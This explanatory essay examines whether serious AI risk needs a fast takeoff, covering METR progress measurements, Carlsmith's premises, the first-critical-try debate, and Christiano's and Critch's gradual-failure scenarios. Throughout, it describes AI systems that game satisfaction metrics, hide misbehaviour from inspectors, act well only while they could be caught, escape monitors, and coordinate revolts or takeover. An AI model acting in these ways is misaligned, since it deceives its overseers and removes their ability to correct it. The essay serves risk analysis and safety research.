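# Whether serious AI risk requires a fast takeoff, and how coordination failure and complacency sustain slow dangers

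## What do fast and slow AI takeoff mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes the passage as an example of a claim it then questions. Many early arguments that AI could end in disaster adopted Good's picture, in which capability jumps in a matter of days or weeks, leaving no time to react.

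The disaster in question is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses a similar definition from Toby Ord, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Under either definition, people could survive the catastrophe but permanently lose control of their future. Most accounts of how this might happen start from poor alignment. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, does what the people it serves want. Carlsmith focuses on a narrower failure, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended because of flaws in their objectives.

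People who discuss whether serious AI risk requires a fast takeoff tend to confuse three different claims: that serious risk does not require fast progress, that speed makes no difference, and that slow progress is as dangerous as fast progress. A person can think that slow progress might end in catastrophe and still think that fast progress is much worse.

### Durations and doublings

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speeds by duration. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate takeoff months or years, and his fast takeoff minutes to days. The duration matters because it limits how people can respond. A government with two days can only carry out plans it already has, while one with two decades can pass a law, watch it fail and pass a better one. Other authors use "fast"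 for takeoffs lasting several months, so a workable definition of a fast takeoff is one too short for institutions to respond to. Whether a takeoff is fast therefore depends partly on the institutions. A slow takeoff runs over years or decades and has large visible effects before the most capable systems exist.

AI Impacts also notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed an economic test that avoids some of the ambiguity. Under his test, a takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

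Christiano's "slow" takeoff is faster than the name suggests. Output that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 23 years at 3%, an ordinary rate for the world economy. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. A slow takeoff therefore includes four years of growth at roughly six times the ordinary rate, and a doubling within twelve months may come soon afterwards. If the whole transition took five or six years, it would count as moderate under Bostrom's definitions, which are based on duration.

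The LessWrong discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this point with a simple model. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. The table shows the results with human output fixed at 1. Year 0 is when AI output catches up with human output.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over previous year |
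|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the four years to year 0, and with ordinary growth in human output it would more than double. The first one-year doubling comes only after that, so the economy passes the test for a slow takeoff. Yet two years before parity the extra growth would look like a good boom, and three years later AI produces three quarters of the world's output.

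Christiano measures takeoff by economic output because he expects AI powerful enough for perhaps 50% growth a year to arrive some years before AI that can double the economy in one year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the fast view, rejects this measure. In his main scenario, growth stays near 5% a year until the catastrophe, so a doubling test would give no warning. The dispute is about whether weaker systems will transform the world before the strongest ones exist, and growth statistics can help only if the weaker systems do.

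### Features that people run together

Speed is one property of a takeoff among several. Carlsmith describes takeoff as the move from some level of AI capability, only moderately beyond that of 2021, to a much higher and riskier one, and he separates five ideas that the literature often treats as a package:

- Fast takeoff: the move happens very quickly.
- Discontinuous takeoff: the move happens much faster than past trends would have led a forecaster to predict.
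- Concentrated takeoff: one actor or group, possibly an AI system itself, ends up with far more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else.
- Intelligence explosion: AI speeds up AI research, and the feedback produces explosive growth in capability for at least some time.
- Recursive self-improvement: one particular AI system improves itself, then uses the improvement to improve itself again.

"Fast" and "discontinuous" are the two features most easily confused. Imagine eight companies whose systems have doubled in ability every four months for several years. The trend holds, and over the next eighteen months all eight go from matching a competent researcher to outperforming whole research institutes. Human engineers do the work, with steadily larger computing budgets. This takeoff is fast but continuous, because the earlier trend predicted it. No company pulls away from the others, and there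 is no intelligence explosion or self-improving machine. Carlsmith points to another case with only some of the features, Bostrom's "hardware overhang", in which computing power is already plentiful when the right software arrives and capability leaps without any feedback loop. Carlsmith thinks all five features can make an important difference, but he denies that serious risk depends on them.

The term for concentration is "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others. A fast takeoff makes such a lead easier to get, because a rival three months behind may be unable to catch up if the whole takeoff lasts only three months. But the lead and the speed are separate, and in the example of the eight companies nobody has a decisive advantage at any point.

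Definitions of the intelligence explosion also vary. Carlsmith's requires only a period of explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They call the milder case "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to keep AI progress accelerating even if researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. This is the version that researchers can try to measure.

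### The measured pace in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the most widely shared measure of the pace of AI progress. It hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a human needed. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person would.

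METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than tripled each year, and had perhaps grown faster since 2024. METR updated the chart on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

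These numbers have become harder to interpret as they have grown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's account of the update, mentions both the progress and the difficulty of measuring it. One problem is a shortage of long tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had. The November suite adds much longer tasks, but the figures for how long they take humans are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

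A deeper problem is that METR's older tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier work. Its November update added tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Ramez Naam makes the same objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that the length of real tasks AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The OpenAI comparison covers only four months at one company, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the developer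 of the Claude models, because Anthropic has not released comparably detailed figures. Still, his data come from actual work, which the benchmarks are meant to represent.

The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which puts models on a single scale using their results on many benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their main finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI's own contribution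 to research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and its warning that the index favours easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

The figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of doing the analysis, and only 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying the details could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research,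 by an amount that is hard to determine.

Acceleration of this sort is not yet self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's supply of computing power and data may still be doing necessary work, even if it did not cause the change of pace. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, tried to work out how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be to keep accelerating without such help. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

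(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a given capability requires) grows relative to research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the authors set this term at 1. For the last term, they estimate that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the Epoch index. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must then raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

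The observed figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and the authors think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They also stress that the return is rising, and the fourfold figure is already out of date. By October, Anthropic staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. METR treats those informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, a twelvefold gain in individual coding speed does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

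Meeting the condition once doesn't guarantee that acceleration will last. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use the same amount of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's computing to zero halves the total, and then the gains stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI might accelerate at narrow, checkable work, including optimising algorithms, while its broader abilities lag, which would fit METR's finding on judgment.

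Forecasts from this evidence diverge widely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads the Anthropic assessment as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, but he says the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. Naam, looking at working data, sees a widening gap between forecast and reality. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months but, according to Infobae, said it has no confidence in that conclusion. Only the companies have some of the numbers that would narrow the disagreement. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no published figure for the share of research spending that any AI developer devotes to running its own models as researchers.

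## Which steps in the case for serious AI risk depend on speed?

Forecasts of the pace of AI differ widely, so it matters how much the case for serious risk depends on speed. The classic argument relied on a fast takeoff at several points. Later authors have tried to make the case without one, but they have had to rely on other claims instead.

### The work speed did in the classic argument

Yudkowsky set out his version mostly between 2005 and 2008, in blog posts and papers, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought similar ideas to a wider public. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) summarises Yudkowsky's reasoning as follows. An AI that is better than people at AI research sets off an intelligence explosion, which ends with a single agent that exceeds all of humanity combined in every mental ability. The process distorts whatever values the designers tried to give the AI. Keeping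 people alive is not the most efficient way to achieve the goals the AI ends up with, so the default outcome is human extinction.

Speed made this argument stronger in three ways. The first is that it left no time to learn from failure. If a system goes from harmless to unstoppable within days, its developers never get to study a dangerous system that they can still switch off. If progress is slow, developers would have to fail to learn for some other reason, and Carlsmith offers two. One is that they may fix the behaviour they can see without fixing its cause. For example, an AI penalised for lying in training may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect. The other is that more capable systems are better at predicting what people will notice, so visible failures may become rarer as the systems become more dangerous. Carlsmith adds that the period of open misbehaviour could be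 short even if capabilities grow gradually, because a system may need much the same understanding to recognise the benefits of power as to recognise the risk of getting caught.

The case for serious AI risk has also relied on speed to give one project, or one AI system, a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Carlsmith suggests that people could instead lose power to many AI systems at once, with none of them dominant. He points out that chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human or institution rules the world. He thinks the human position would be "tenuous" after any kind of takeoff if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in ways nobody intended and those systems drove most scientific, technological and economic growth.

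Finally, a fast takeoff would leave institutions no time to intervene. A slow catastrophe can happen only if governments and companies have time to act and don't use it. Carlsmith expects this mainly because of competition. Safe methods may be more expensive or perform worse, and without strong coordination, developers who accept those disadvantages fall behind those who don't.

In a slow catastrophe, warnings have to mislead people, people have to lose control across many systems, and institutions have to hold back from acting, possibly for years. These three conditions are harder to defend than the premise of a fast takeoff. A sufficiently fast takeoff produces all three together, but anyone who drops speed from the argument has to give reasons for each. The conditions are still connected, because developers in a race also have less patience for thorough repairs.

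### Carlsmith's six premises

In Carlsmith's experience, people often assume that existential risk requires some combination of his five takeoff features. The argument in his 2021 report assumes none of them and starts from the abilities of AI systems and the incentives of the people who build them.

The report is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They understand, with reasonable accuracy, what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", and gives the following probabilities for the period up to 2070.

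| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
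| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all the premises are true, about 5%. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith asks readers not to put too much weight on the exact numbers. With his low-end and high-end estimates, the same calculation gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Using many premises also tends to bias the total downward, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, although he admits that he had become used to thinking in terms of six. The total also leaves out catastrophes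 that do not meet all six premises.

Takeoff speed has little effect on premises 1, 2 and 6. Whether anyone can build APS systems by 2070 depends on when a takeoff begins, which is separate from how long it lasts. The incentives to build them come from their usefulness. Premise 6 is mostly a judgment about what would make the future worse.

Speed somewhat affects premise 3, because a longer takeoff gives researchers more time to find methods that work, though it doesn't guarantee that those methods will be cheap enough for everyone to use. Speed also affects premise 4. Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that the trillion-dollar failures never happen, partly because he expects "warning shots", smaller failures in weaker systems that people notice and correct. If the first warning shots come shortly before highly capable systems, people will have less time to act on them.

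Speed matters most to premise 5, which depends on whether people correct failures in time. According to Carlsmith, rapid escalation makes correction harder because people have less experience of failures, less time to respond, and more upheaval around them as they do. A lead of a few months also becomes a larger advantage in absolute terms, including for an AI system that is seeking power. He thinks it far from certain that, in a slower takeoff, failures costing a trillion dollars would grow into the loss of human control. Companies could recall products, legislatures could pass laws, and a bad enough incident could lead to a worldwide ban on some kinds of system.

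If slow progress halved the probability that failures go uncorrected, from 40% to 20%, and changed nothing else, the total would also halve, from 5.1% to 2.6%. If it halved the probability of the trillion-dollar failures as well, the total would be 1.3%, or about one in 78. Reducing the original 5.1% to one in a thousand through better correction alone would require a better than 99% chance of containing failures on that scale.

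Suppose the takeoff is so fast that correction is impossible. Premise 5 becomes certain, and the total rises to about 13%, five times the 2.6% that results from a 20% chance of uncorrected failure. Speed matters a great deal on these numbers, but a 2.6% chance of permanent disempowerment is still a serious risk. Carlsmith's 40% covers takeoffs of every speed, so his figure for slow takeoffs alone would presumably be lower.

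### Garfinkel's objection

Before Carlsmith's report, the researcher Ben Garfinkel had argued that the classic arguments relied on a discontinuous jump in capability without establishing that one would happen. He and several others also thought that the arguments for AI risk had shifted over time. This complaint is fair, because people who give up a premise but keep the conclusion owe others a new argument for it.

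Carlsmith denies that his own reasons have changed much. His basic worry, shared by various others he knows, was always that advanced AI agents would be very powerful and that those with faulty objectives might have reason to disempower people.

Garfinkel also gave a reason to expect gradual progress to be safer, which Carlsmith quotes. If AI systems do tend to develop goals that diverge from what people want, and progress is gradual, then signs of the problem should appear well before it is out of hand. People would "presumably or hopefully" stop building systems that kept failing in such a confusing way, and they would have plenty of time to work on solutions.

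Carlsmith accepts much of the first half. He expects people to notice and correct power-seeking in comparatively weak systems, and he agrees that early warnings are better than late ones. But he thinks relying on the second half is overoptimistic. He thinks that at some point nearly all cautious and responsible developers may know that the available AI agents are prone to seek power in circumstances that could well arise. Less cautious developers may use the agents anyway, because they think the risk is lower or because they want the profit, which would put pressure on the cautious ones to follow.

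Garfinkel's objection therefore applies most strongly to scenarios in which nobody sees the danger coming. It applies less to scenarios in which people see the danger and carry on, since those depend on how companies and governments behave. Garfinkel's "presumably" and Carlsmith's pessimism are both predictions about that behaviour.

### The exchange over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The same disagreement came back in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. They claim that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test" of aligning it.

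Collier worries about superintelligent AI herself, but she thinks this claim depends on a fast takeoff that the book barely mentions. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, she expects people to have more than one shot, because they can learn from systems that resemble the dangerous ones. She points out that progress so far has followed fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but she thinks it has spent plenty of time in between. Yudkowsky answered that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, but Collier still finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain without "some radical discontinuity".

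In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms defended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* against Collier's review, which had originally described an intelligence explosion as "load-bearing for everything that follows". Harms checked whether the book's main claims require one. Those claims are that developers train AI systems without understanding how they work, that training for general competence gives the systems goals of their own, and that power is useful for almost any goal. None of them depends on speed. Harms thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if AI progresses relatively slowly.

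He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote their fictional disaster around an AI that cannot improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. A reader commenting on *More Was Possible* says that the AI, called Sable, considers an intelligence explosion but decides against it for now because it has not solved how to align its successor. Harms also objects to treating continuous progress as slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development, extrapolated what its forecasters saw as the existing trend and arrived at an intelligence explosion.

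In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she had used "the most extreme formulation" and that it was not accurate. Her remaining, narrower objection was that Sable breaks radically from earlier systems. In the story, engineers leave Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and by the end it has a workable escape plan and a way of thinking that its monitors cannot follow. Another participant replied that the book describes earlier models having similar thoughts, and that large training runs often combine several technical advances. If so, Sable's escape is the first time a familiar tendency succeeds, which has to happen at some point in any story of gradual takeover.

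Collier's other point, about certainty, does more to explain the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that no current plan can work and that everyone will die. Collier would have agreed with a book claiming "an unacceptably high chance" of that outcome, but she also thinks there is a strong argument that people might be fine because progress will be gradual. Harms is right that the case for serious risk doesn't need an intelligence explosion. But the book's title expresses certainty, and as Collier argues, it is much harder to be certain of disaster if people get years of practice on similar systems.

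### The first attempt that must not fail

Neither of them persuaded the other about the one shot, which Yudkowsky had earlier called the "first critical try". He meant the first time developers run an AI that could take over the world if they have failed to align it. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he found it lethal that developers must succeed on that try with methods nobody has yet tested and simplified. He did not claim that alignment was impossible given a hundred years and unlimited retries. A slow takeoff gives developers more years, but they may still get no second chance if the first critical try fails.

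Harms agrees that gradual progress lets developers practise on weaker systems and that going slowly is broadly helpful. But he argues that an AI that tries to take over and fails gives them no direct experience of an AI strong enough to succeed. He compares developers to engineers who already know a lot about spacecraft but have time for only one mission to deflect a killer asteroid.

The asteroid comparison combines two problems, a deadline and the inability to try again. One participant in the discussion of *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) observed that the asteroid sets a deadline, and that with earlier detection engineers could launch a mission, watch it miss and launch another. Switching on a superintelligence, however, is a critical try because the superintelligence could prevent anyone from trying again. Slower progress postpones the deadline but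 does not make a successful takeover reversible, so the argument for a first critical try does not depend on a fast takeoff.

The argument does require an AI that can succeed in taking over, and Collier questions how soon one would exist. A system "capable of taking over the world" can do so by definition, but one that exceeds human experts in many fields might still be unable to. The biological engineering in MIRI's scenarios, for example, might require many slow laboratory experiments. During that period people could contain failures, correct the next version and build better defences, perhaps with help from other AI systems. If they could do this at every step, no single release would have to be perfect.

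In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith describes when such step-by-step containment could fail. He starts with the case of a single AI agent that could take over without help from other agents. He thinks people can plausibly avoid this situation, and should try to, by keeping power distributed and continually improving their defences. That is easier if no agent can gain a lot of relative power very quickly, so slow progress helps.

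Containment may create a different danger, though. People might need a superintelligent AI working on cybersecurity to stop a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to supervise an assistant whose behaviour they cannot understand. Eventually the agents could be powerful enough as a group to defeat everyone else if they all cooperated. Each would be under control only because the others were helping to control it, and the first critical try would come when people began to depend on the whole group. Carlsmith thinks some group of AI agents will probably reach this position if development continues unabated.

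People could still defend themselves by using simpler tools whose properties they can check and by restricting the channels through which AI agents communicate. Carlsmith thinks such restrictions could be an important safeguard while systems are only somewhat superhuman, but difficult to maintain with much more capable ones.

AI agents might not need to communicate to rebel at around the same time. A war or a natural disaster could make a grab for power attractive to many of them at once, and one agent's visible rebellion could encourage others to join. The danger depends partly on how close together they act. If one agent escapes and starts copying itself across data centres in one country, and a second does the same elsewhere six months later, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins. If the second escapes only a few days later, people have to deal with both together.

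So the containment objection works well against the scenario of one machine overpowering the world, but less well against a growing population of AI agents that people depend on for their own defence. Even an unavoidable critical try can succeed. As Carlsmith notes, people must avoid any existential risk the first time, and engineers have sometimes succeeded at hard things on the first attempt, including the moon landing. They practised in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough for them to learn what they needed.

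The main dispute is whether AI allows that kind of practice. Christiano has complained that Yudkowsky often equivocates between saying that alignment must work on the first critical try and saying that earlier experiments can teach nothing about it. Yudkowsky's defenders in the *Irretrievability* discussion replied that the question was always whether developers would learn enough. Nobody in that discussion had a way to measure how much of what works on weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, so it is hard to justify either near-certainty of failure or confidence that gradual practice will suffice.

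Another participant described the problem as one of control, in which a system is lost when it goes off course faster than its operators can correct it. One example was NASA's Mars Observer spacecraft. Vapour built up in it over eleven months without any sensor registering a problem, so the engineers had plenty of time to act but didn't know they needed to.

Harms has since described what would make slow progress more useful. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, he sets aside his own beliefs and imagines that ordinary training produces AI that more or less accepts correction from people. Developers could then use slow, careful iteration to make it accept correction fully, although he still calls the process "fraught". He says this gives him a better sense of what gradualists such as Collier may be hoping for. If early systems resist correction and hide their resistance, developers have a much weaker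 starting point, whether progress is fast or slow.

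## What could go wrong if competing organisations hand decisions to AI one step at a time?

Carlsmith worries about a growing population of AI agents that people depend on for their defence. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, had already described how companies and governments could create such a population without deciding to, by handing over one decision after another. He thinks failure will probably look different from the popular picture of a single malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive strategic advantage.

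His account depends on AI being widely used before anything terrible happens, which becomes less likely as takeoff gets faster. In a fast enough takeoff, he expects much the same problems to arise inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. He thinks fast progress makes the problems worse, but he is "scared even if we have several years".

### Getting what people can measure

Some goals are much easier to measure than others. Christiano contrasts persuading someone with helping them find out what is true, and reducing reported crime with preventing crime. Organisations can pursue measurable goals by trial and error. A campaign that wants Bob's vote can test a thousand messages and keep the ones that work, but Bob has no quick way to test whether his vote will help create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning widens this gap by letting organisations search through far more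 strategies for achieving whatever they can measure.

A broadband company might reward its support department based on the satisfaction scores customers give after getting in touch. As a first step in delegating to AI, it might have a system draft replies that staff read before sending. Customers would get quicker and clearer answers, so the score and the service would both improve.

Next, managers let the system send its own replies, offer small refunds and choose when to request a score. Through trial and error, it learns to request scores just after a refund and rarely from customers whose connection is still broken, so the score goes up again. A manager reads some conversations, notices this and changes the target to penalise cancellations and formal complaints too. The system then learns to steer angry customers into filing an "enquiry", which doesn't count as a complaint, and to offer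 discounts that make cancelling confusing.

By now the system handles a million conversations a week, too many for people to check, so the company buys a second AI system to audit the first. The managers can't check most of the audits either. They train the auditor on whether its reports convince them, so it gets better at writing convincing reports. In the last round, the AI systems also choose which faults to repair and what to tell the regulator. Anyone who suspects the service has got worse has to rely on figures from the same systems.

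The managers in this example fixed every problem they saw. Christiano expects people across society to do the same for a while, by noticing failures, choosing better measures and banning particular abuses. Later that work will become too complicated for unaided people, so they will automate it, and the automated system will pursue a measurable goal of its own. Eventually any large reform will have to overcome the combined efforts of millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

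People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they do get richer for a while, and experts can argue in good faith about whether the AI systems serve worse purposes than shareholders or corrupt officials did. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano uses the phrase "going out with a whimper" for this outcome, in which people gradually lose any real ability to influence where society goes.

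In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested one round of this process. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model played an audience of 20 characters and chose between competing versions, and the winning versions were used to train Qwen and Llama. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. In one case, the trained Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained version about 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

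The effect was modest and did not appear in every case. After the same kind of training, Llama's sales pitches misrepresented the product 2.6% of the time, up from 2.3%. Its social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. One version of Qwen misrepresented products more often but gained almost no sales from it. Real people preferred Llama's trained sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices. The experiment supports Christiano's claim that training for approval can make AI less honest, but it had no managers to correct the target and no second round in which the models could get around the correction.

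### From a slow build-up to a sudden end

The broadband company's systems do what their training rewarded, even when that serves customers badly. Christiano also worries about AI systems that seek influence for their own purposes. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that wanted influence would try to score well because systems that score poorly get replaced. Two support systems could get identical results, one because it is trying to help customers and the other because it is trying to keep control of as many decisions as possible. Managers who give more responsibility to whichever system seems more helpful are rewarding the appearance of helpfulness, which either system can produce.

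Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek it, while few goals match what its designers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one that roughly does the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to gain from pretending to. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

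Once such systems are in use, the people checking them need to understand the systems better than the systems understand them. When AI is more sophisticated than its inspectors, the inspectors must also be AI, and the same doubts apply to them. Some systems will fail openly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Christiano thinks people may get good at stopping small failures and so never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for a thorough solution.

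An influence-seeking AI system does best by behaving well while society can still recover from many automated systems failing together. Once recovery is no longer possible, it may do better by preparing for its position after a collapse. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, which creates conditions that other systems weren't trained for, so they fail too. Frightened people make further mistakes. The collapse could also happen without visible destruction, if military leaders give an order and find that it isn't carried out.

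As Carlsmith noted, a shock such as a war could prompt many AI agents to rebel at around the same time. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano compares this to a coup. There are two stable situations, one in which every system behaves because the others would stop or report a lone rebel, and one in which nothing deters any of them. Even systems from different companies may rebel together, because similar training can give them the same flaw.

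A shock such as a war could allow a revolt by AI systems to succeed when people would otherwise have contained it. Suppose 100 AI systems run a country's essential services, and people can contain a revolt by fewer than 40 of them. If 15 turn against their operators, they cause disruption but people contain them. But if a war reduces the number that people can contain to 10, the same 15 may succeed, and any system that would join a winning side now has a reason to join them. Christiano thought that if every system trained with deep learning had turned on people at the time of his talk, people would probably have been fine. He called his scenarios fairly plausible, with a probability in the "tens of percent".

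Companies may take years to hand over control to AI, but *What failure looks like* describes the final breakdown as a "rapid phase transition". A government that waits for an undeniable emergency could have only days to respond, even after years of slow takeoff.

The build-up might not be very long. In the discussion under Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that a half-controlled world would be unstable. Either people would still have fairly well-aligned AI and would use it to align the rest and undo most of the manipulation, or they would have lost the power to do that and would soon lose almost everything. Christiano agreed that an openly violent takeover could come perhaps a year after the loss of control, and that his description of the gradual failure was misleading on this point. He had focused on the gradual failure because he thinks it covers the last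 period in which people could still change the outcome.

### The production web

Christiano's scenarios begin with AI systems whose goals differ from people's. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch shifted attention to competition between the organisations that use AI systems. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors exist and none dominates.

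In Critch's main story, software companies sell AI tools that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use the tools fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt them. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with each other because they make deals faster than companies that wait for people. One of them automates engineering as well. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages. Critch calls the result a "production web", a network of companies that can operate without any outside input.

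At first the change looks like a success because goods are plentiful and cheap. This also makes it hard to sue the companies or break them up under laws that define harm by its effect on consumers. The companies stop using banks because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Even the boards of directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone is sure something is wrong, people rely on the companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until people can no longer survive.

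This is a coordination failure, with no single company or machine as its cause. Nearly everyone would prefer to avoid the outcome, but nobody can safely prevent it by changing course alone. Critch calls the underlying pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever participants carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can take the lead without changing the destination. To keep one person from going to the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to stop that person alone.

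Critch retells the production web scenario with the steps in a different order. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the booming companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Each version ends the same way because competition acts like a control loop. A company or country that keeps a slower human step loses business until it drops the step or stops mattering. Aligning one AI system or closing one company leaves the loop in place. Critch would also weaken the loop by reducing competitive pressure and creating better ways for rivals to cooperate.

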